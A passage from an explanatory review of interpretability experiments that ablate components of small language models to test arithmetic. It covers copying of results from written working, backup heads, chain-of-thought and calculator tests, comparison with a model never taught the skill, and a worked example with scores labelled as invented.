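Gemma's scores are low partly because the format confused it. It got only 60.4% right even with flawless working.

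The models answered correctly when the working ended in the right result, even if every step before it was wrong, and failed when only the final result was wrong. Qwen and Llama then gave that wrong number as their answer more than 90% of the time. They did better when the working stopped before the result, so they could finish some of these calculations but didn't when there was a number to copy. About three-quarters of the problems needed only one more operation at that point.

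To find the heads that do the copying, the experiment ranked heads by how strongly they attend to the result just before the model answers. It then zeroed the top five and tested the models on other problems, with the complete working supplied:

| Model | Intact | Top five heads zeroed | Five random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.0% | 79.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |
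| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copying in Qwen depends on more heads. Its accuracy was still 85.5% with 14 heads zeroed, but fell to 22.0% with 20. In Gemma, zeroing head 14.4, which isn't one of the top five, lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, but replacing its output with an average lowered it by only 0.5. Replacing the outputs of the top 20 heads with averages lowered accuracy by 52 points in Gemma and 33.5 in Qwen, while Llama never lost more than 6.5 with averages. Llama's result is the clearest with zeroing and the weakest with averages, so zeroing itself may have caused some of its 20-point drop.

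The ablated Llama gave 21 wrong answers. None was a straight copy, and 14 were two or three times the right answer. *The Readout Shortcut* interprets these as errors in recalculating, and concludes that the heads are used for copying and not for arithmetic in general. But if the model recalculated and got the wrong answer, the ablation may have damaged its arithmetic. Testing the ablated model on bare sums would have been more informative.

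Damaged copying could therefore explain part of a drop in GSM8K scores, such as the one Ma and colleagues reported. It can't explain failures on bare sums, like those Yu and Ananiadou used, because the prompt doesn't contain the result.

Comparing the final answer with the working can show which step failed. If the working ends with "47 + 38 = 85" and the model then answers 58, it has failed to copy the result. If it writes "47 + 38 = 75" and answers 75, it has failed to calculate. When the three intact models wrote their own working, their answers matched the last number in it 96 to 97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time even when the answer was wrong. A clear drop in this rate after an ablation would suggest that the ablation damaged copying.

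Larger models copy planted wrong numbers less often. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen did so only 9.5% of the time, but it still depended heavily on the right result appearing in the working, so the check is worth making for larger models too.

### Parts that point to the answer but aren't needed

Researchers often look for important components by comparing each one's output with the vectors of all the tokens, which shows the answers that the component promotes. A component can promote the right answer without being necessary for it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, give a clear example from Llama-3-8B. They wanted to know whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do, and needed reliable explanations to compare with the agents' own. They therefore tested ten components themselves,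 on 99 sums of three numbers that the model gets right. Five of the components were in later layers:

| Component | How often the right answer is among its top tokens | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 31 | 56.6% (top five) | 99.0% |
| MLP in layer 29 | 39.4% (top five) | 100% |
| Head 28.18 | 45.5% (top three) | 100% |
| Head 26.3 | 39.4% (top three) | 100% |
| MLP in layer 20 | 5.1% (top five) | 73.7% |

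Of the five components, the only one the model clearly needs hardly ever promotes the answer directly. The MLP in layer 31 promotes the right answer most often, but it promotes the three operands almost as strongly, so it may only be promoting numbers in general. Head 26.3 gives less than 3% of its attention to the operands. One of the agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, described seven of the ten components wrongly, often because it treated a component's pointing to the answer as evidence that the component helped produce it.

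These results come from removing one component at a time, so they don't show what would happen if several were missing. The other five components are the heads in layers 15 and 16 that *All for One* found carrying the operands. Three of them carry the third number, and Khan and colleagues zeroed these in combination:

| Heads zeroed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 15.31 | 98.0% |
| 15.3 | 74.7% |
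| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41.4% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12.1% |

Zeroing head 16.1 alone made no difference. Testing each head separately would make 15.31 and 16.1 look unimportant, and removing only 15.3 would leave three-quarters of the model's accuracy intact.

This is direct evidence that the model has backups for arithmetic, but not that it reacts to damage. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so head 15.31 can't respond to the loss of 15.3. It must be sending the same information as before, and later layers depend on it more because the other copy is missing. Head 16.1 is one layer later, so it could in principle respond.

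Other parts of a model sometimes change their behaviour after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer is ablated, another increases its effect, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation to be imperfect and noisy. In GPT-2 Small, removing the three heads that contribute most to the correct name in the IOI task lowers that name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight other heads nearly triple their combined contribution and compensate for much of the loss.

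Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a way to find such backups. They measure the effect of ablating a component $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set $S$ of main components, and rank components by the growth in that effect:

$$\text{growth}_u = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

Their $E$ measures the change in the model's whole set of output probabilities, but accuracy can illustrate the idea. Zeroing head 15.31 lowers accuracy by 2.0 points when head 15.3 is present and by 33.3 points when head 15.3 is absent, so the effect grows by 31.3 points. On the IOI task, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model.

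Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they found were reacting to the damage. After removing the main heads, they held the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, and the lead fell by another 0.90. It fell by 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. The same test on head 15.31 would change nothing, since its output can't have changed.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such heads already counteract the main heads in the intact model, and that this only looks like repair once the main heads are removed. Under either explanation, a small drop after an ablation can't show that the removed part was unimportant.

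Gong and colleagues didn't study arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues removed ten heads from LLaMA2-7B, the model still got about three in ten sums right, and it isn't known whether backup heads were responsible. An experimenter could find out by repeating the whole search on the ablated model and removing any heads that have become important, until the search finds no more. Each round needs its own random control, because a model that has already lost many heads is easier to disrupt.

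### Written steps, counting and calculators

Most ablation experiments on plain sums require an immediate answer. A model that can't produce 85 immediately after "47 + 38 =" might still reach it by writing 40 + 30 = 70, 7 + 8 = 15 and 70 + 15 = 85. It could also count up from 47, which requires continuing a sequence and keeping track of the steps. In LLaMA2-7B, the most important heads for continuing sequences differ from the main heads for sums, so counting might survive an ablation that disables addition.

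Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, come closest to testing this. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 short word problems. They looked for heads whose activity during written working, when patched into a run without working, moves the output towards the one that working produces. They then zeroed these heads and tested the model on the bare equations, on the problems with an immediate answer, and on the problems with written steps:

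| Heads zeroed | Bare equation | Immediate answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Chosen heads | 9.4% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Random heads | 34.4% | 15.6% | 37.5% |

Written steps didn't help the damaged model. It solved no problems with steps, down from 21 before the damage, but still got three of the bare equations right. But Dura and colleagues chose the heads for their role in written working rather than calculation, so it isn't surprising that working suffered most. Some failures were also unrelated to calculation, such as leaving out the phrase "The answer is" or mixing up the question with the worked example in the prompt.

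Removing even random heads cut the score with written steps by almost half, perhaps because a longer answer offers more chances for error, but it did not lower the score on bare equations. A stricter control removed heads chosen by their response to random activity. In one version, this lowered the score with steps to 12.5% and the score on equations to 18.8%, which makes the effect of the targeted heads look less distinctive. The test had only 32 problems, so each one changes the score by about three percentage points.

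No published experiment seems to have ablated components chosen for their role in sums and then compared the model's immediate answers with those it gives when it writes out steps, counts or uses a calculator. The models pruned with MathNeuro could write out their steps and still failed at GSM8K, but nobody tested them on sums with immediate answers. It is therefore unknown whether the 320 neurons that Du and colleagues removed from Llama-3-8B are necessary for all addition or only for addition in one pass.

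Giving an ablated model a calculator tests whether it can still read a problem, choose the operation, copy the numbers into the calculator and copy the result out. It doesn't test whether the model can calculate. If the model fails at word problems without a calculator but solves them with one, the ablation has probably damaged calculation and left the understanding of the problems intact. If the goal is to stop the model from producing correct sums at all, however, a calculator would undo the ablation in practice.

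*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), the closest experiment with tools, tested models trained to forget an algorithm by giving them a programming problem that calls for it and a Python interpreter. Hints greatly narrowed the gap between these models and the originals. With the more detailed hints, a version of Qwen3-4B that had forgotten the algorithm produced it more often than the original did. The models tended to give up after several failed attempts, so the experimenters added feedback to help them revise their programs. An ablated model might likewise need several attempts, or a suggestion to count, to show what it can still do.

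### A model that never learned the skill

Another way to judge an ablated model is to compare it with one that never had the ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about 300 million parameters from scratch. One learned from English text and all four arithmetic operations. The other learned from English text, addition and subtraction, with more English in place of multiplication and division. The arithmetic included equations and short word problems, so the second model could read numerals and follow a word problem but had no practice in multiplying or dividing.

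Lee and colleagues then trained the first model to imitate the second on all four operations, until their output probabilities were almost the same. The first model now answered as if it had never learned to multiply either. But when Lee and colleagues trained the models on multiplication and division, the first model regained these skills much faster than the second, or a fresh network trained to imitate the second, could learn them.

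The imitator must therefore have kept much of what it needs to multiply. No test of the two models' answers could have shown that the imitator's ability was only suppressed while the never-taught model had none. The imitator's close match to a never-taught model was weak evidence that its ability was gone, and a low score after an ablation is even weaker evidence.

The same applies to established methods of suppressing a skill. Lee and colleagues tried one that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about multiplication and division. Accuracy on these fell from about 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell only from 87.5% to 80%. The method had mainly hidden the skill, even though these scores look like selective removal.

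Lee and colleagues changed their models by training, not ablation, so their results can't show whether ablation suppresses arithmetic or removes it. Ablation deletes part of the mechanism, whereas the imitator may have kept all of it. But an ablation that deletes only the last step, such as the neurons that turn a sum into a numeral, would leave the earlier calculation intact.

To test whether the ablated model still calculates the answer, an experimenter could train a classifier to read the right answer from the model's running state. Success alone wouldn't prove that the model had calculated it, because the state also contains the operands and the classifier might learn to combine them itself. The experimenter could check for this by training the same kind of classifier on a never-taught model. If that classifier did much worse, the ablated model would probably still be calculating.

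The comparison requires training a model from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for models much larger than these. Lee and colleagues also used only numbers from 1 to 20 for multiplication, which makes 400 ordered pairs. Their models could have memorised every product, so the experiment may test remembered times tables more than a procedure for multiplying.

### A worked judgement

Suppose someone ablates 300 neurons chosen for their effect on two-digit addition and, as a control, 300 random neurons from the same layers. The scores below are invented, with 500 questions per test. The model is allowed to write out its working for the word problems.

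| Task | Chance | Before | After | After random control | Relative drop above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sums | 0% | 94% | 6% | 93% | 94% |
| Sums with written steps | 0% | 98% | 61% | 96% | 38% |
| Copying a number | 0% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 1% |
| Comparing two numbers | 50% | 95% | 88% | 94% | 16% |
| Word problems | 0% | 70% | 24% | 67% | 66% |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 75% | 72% | 73% | 6% |

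The model has lost nearly all its ability to add in one pass. Removing the random neurons instead lowered its score by only one point, so the number of neurons removed can't explain the loss.

The score for copying a number hardly changed, so the model can still read and write numerals. If it had dropped to 20%, the failure on direct sums would be little evidence that the model had lost the ability to calculate.

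The model still gets 61% of sums right when it writes out the steps, ten times as many as when it answers directly. If each sum takes three smaller ones, the model gets about 85% of the smaller ones right, since 0.85³ is about 0.61. It may be remembering facts like 7 + 8 = 15 or still calculating them. Before drawing a conclusion, the experimenter should test one-digit sums directly and read the written steps to see whether the model is adding in parts or counting.

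**Comparing two numbers.** The seven-point drop is too large to be chance with 500 questions, and the control lost only one point. The ablation slightly damaged the model's ability to compare sizes, so it isn't perfectly selective, but most of that ability remains.

**The word-problem score** is the hardest result to interpret, because errors may come from either of the steps that *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) separates: inferring from "buys" that the problem calls for addition, and computing 5 + 3. The model kept 62% of its accuracy on sums with steps. If a typical word problem needs two such sums, calculation errors alone would reduce the score from 70% to about 27%, since 0.62² is about 0.38. The actual score is 24%, so there is little sign that the model understands the problems less well. Asking it only for the expression, such as "5 + 3", would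 test this directly.

Other ablations may damage understanding more. When Zhang and colleagues removed the four text-reading heads along with the six that matter for plain sums, the loss on GSM8K rose from 52% to 65%.

The ablation lowers the reading comprehension score by three points, while ablating random neurons lowers it by two. There is no sign of general damage beyond what any ablation of this size would cause.

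The ablation has removed most of the model's ability to add two-digit numbers in one pass and slightly reduced its ability to compare numbers, but the model can still calculate. The case for lost calculation would be much stronger if the score with written steps had also fallen to around 5%, one-digit sums had failed too, and copying had stayed at 99%. Even then, the experimenter would need to repeat the test with a second kind of ablation and search the damaged model for backup components.
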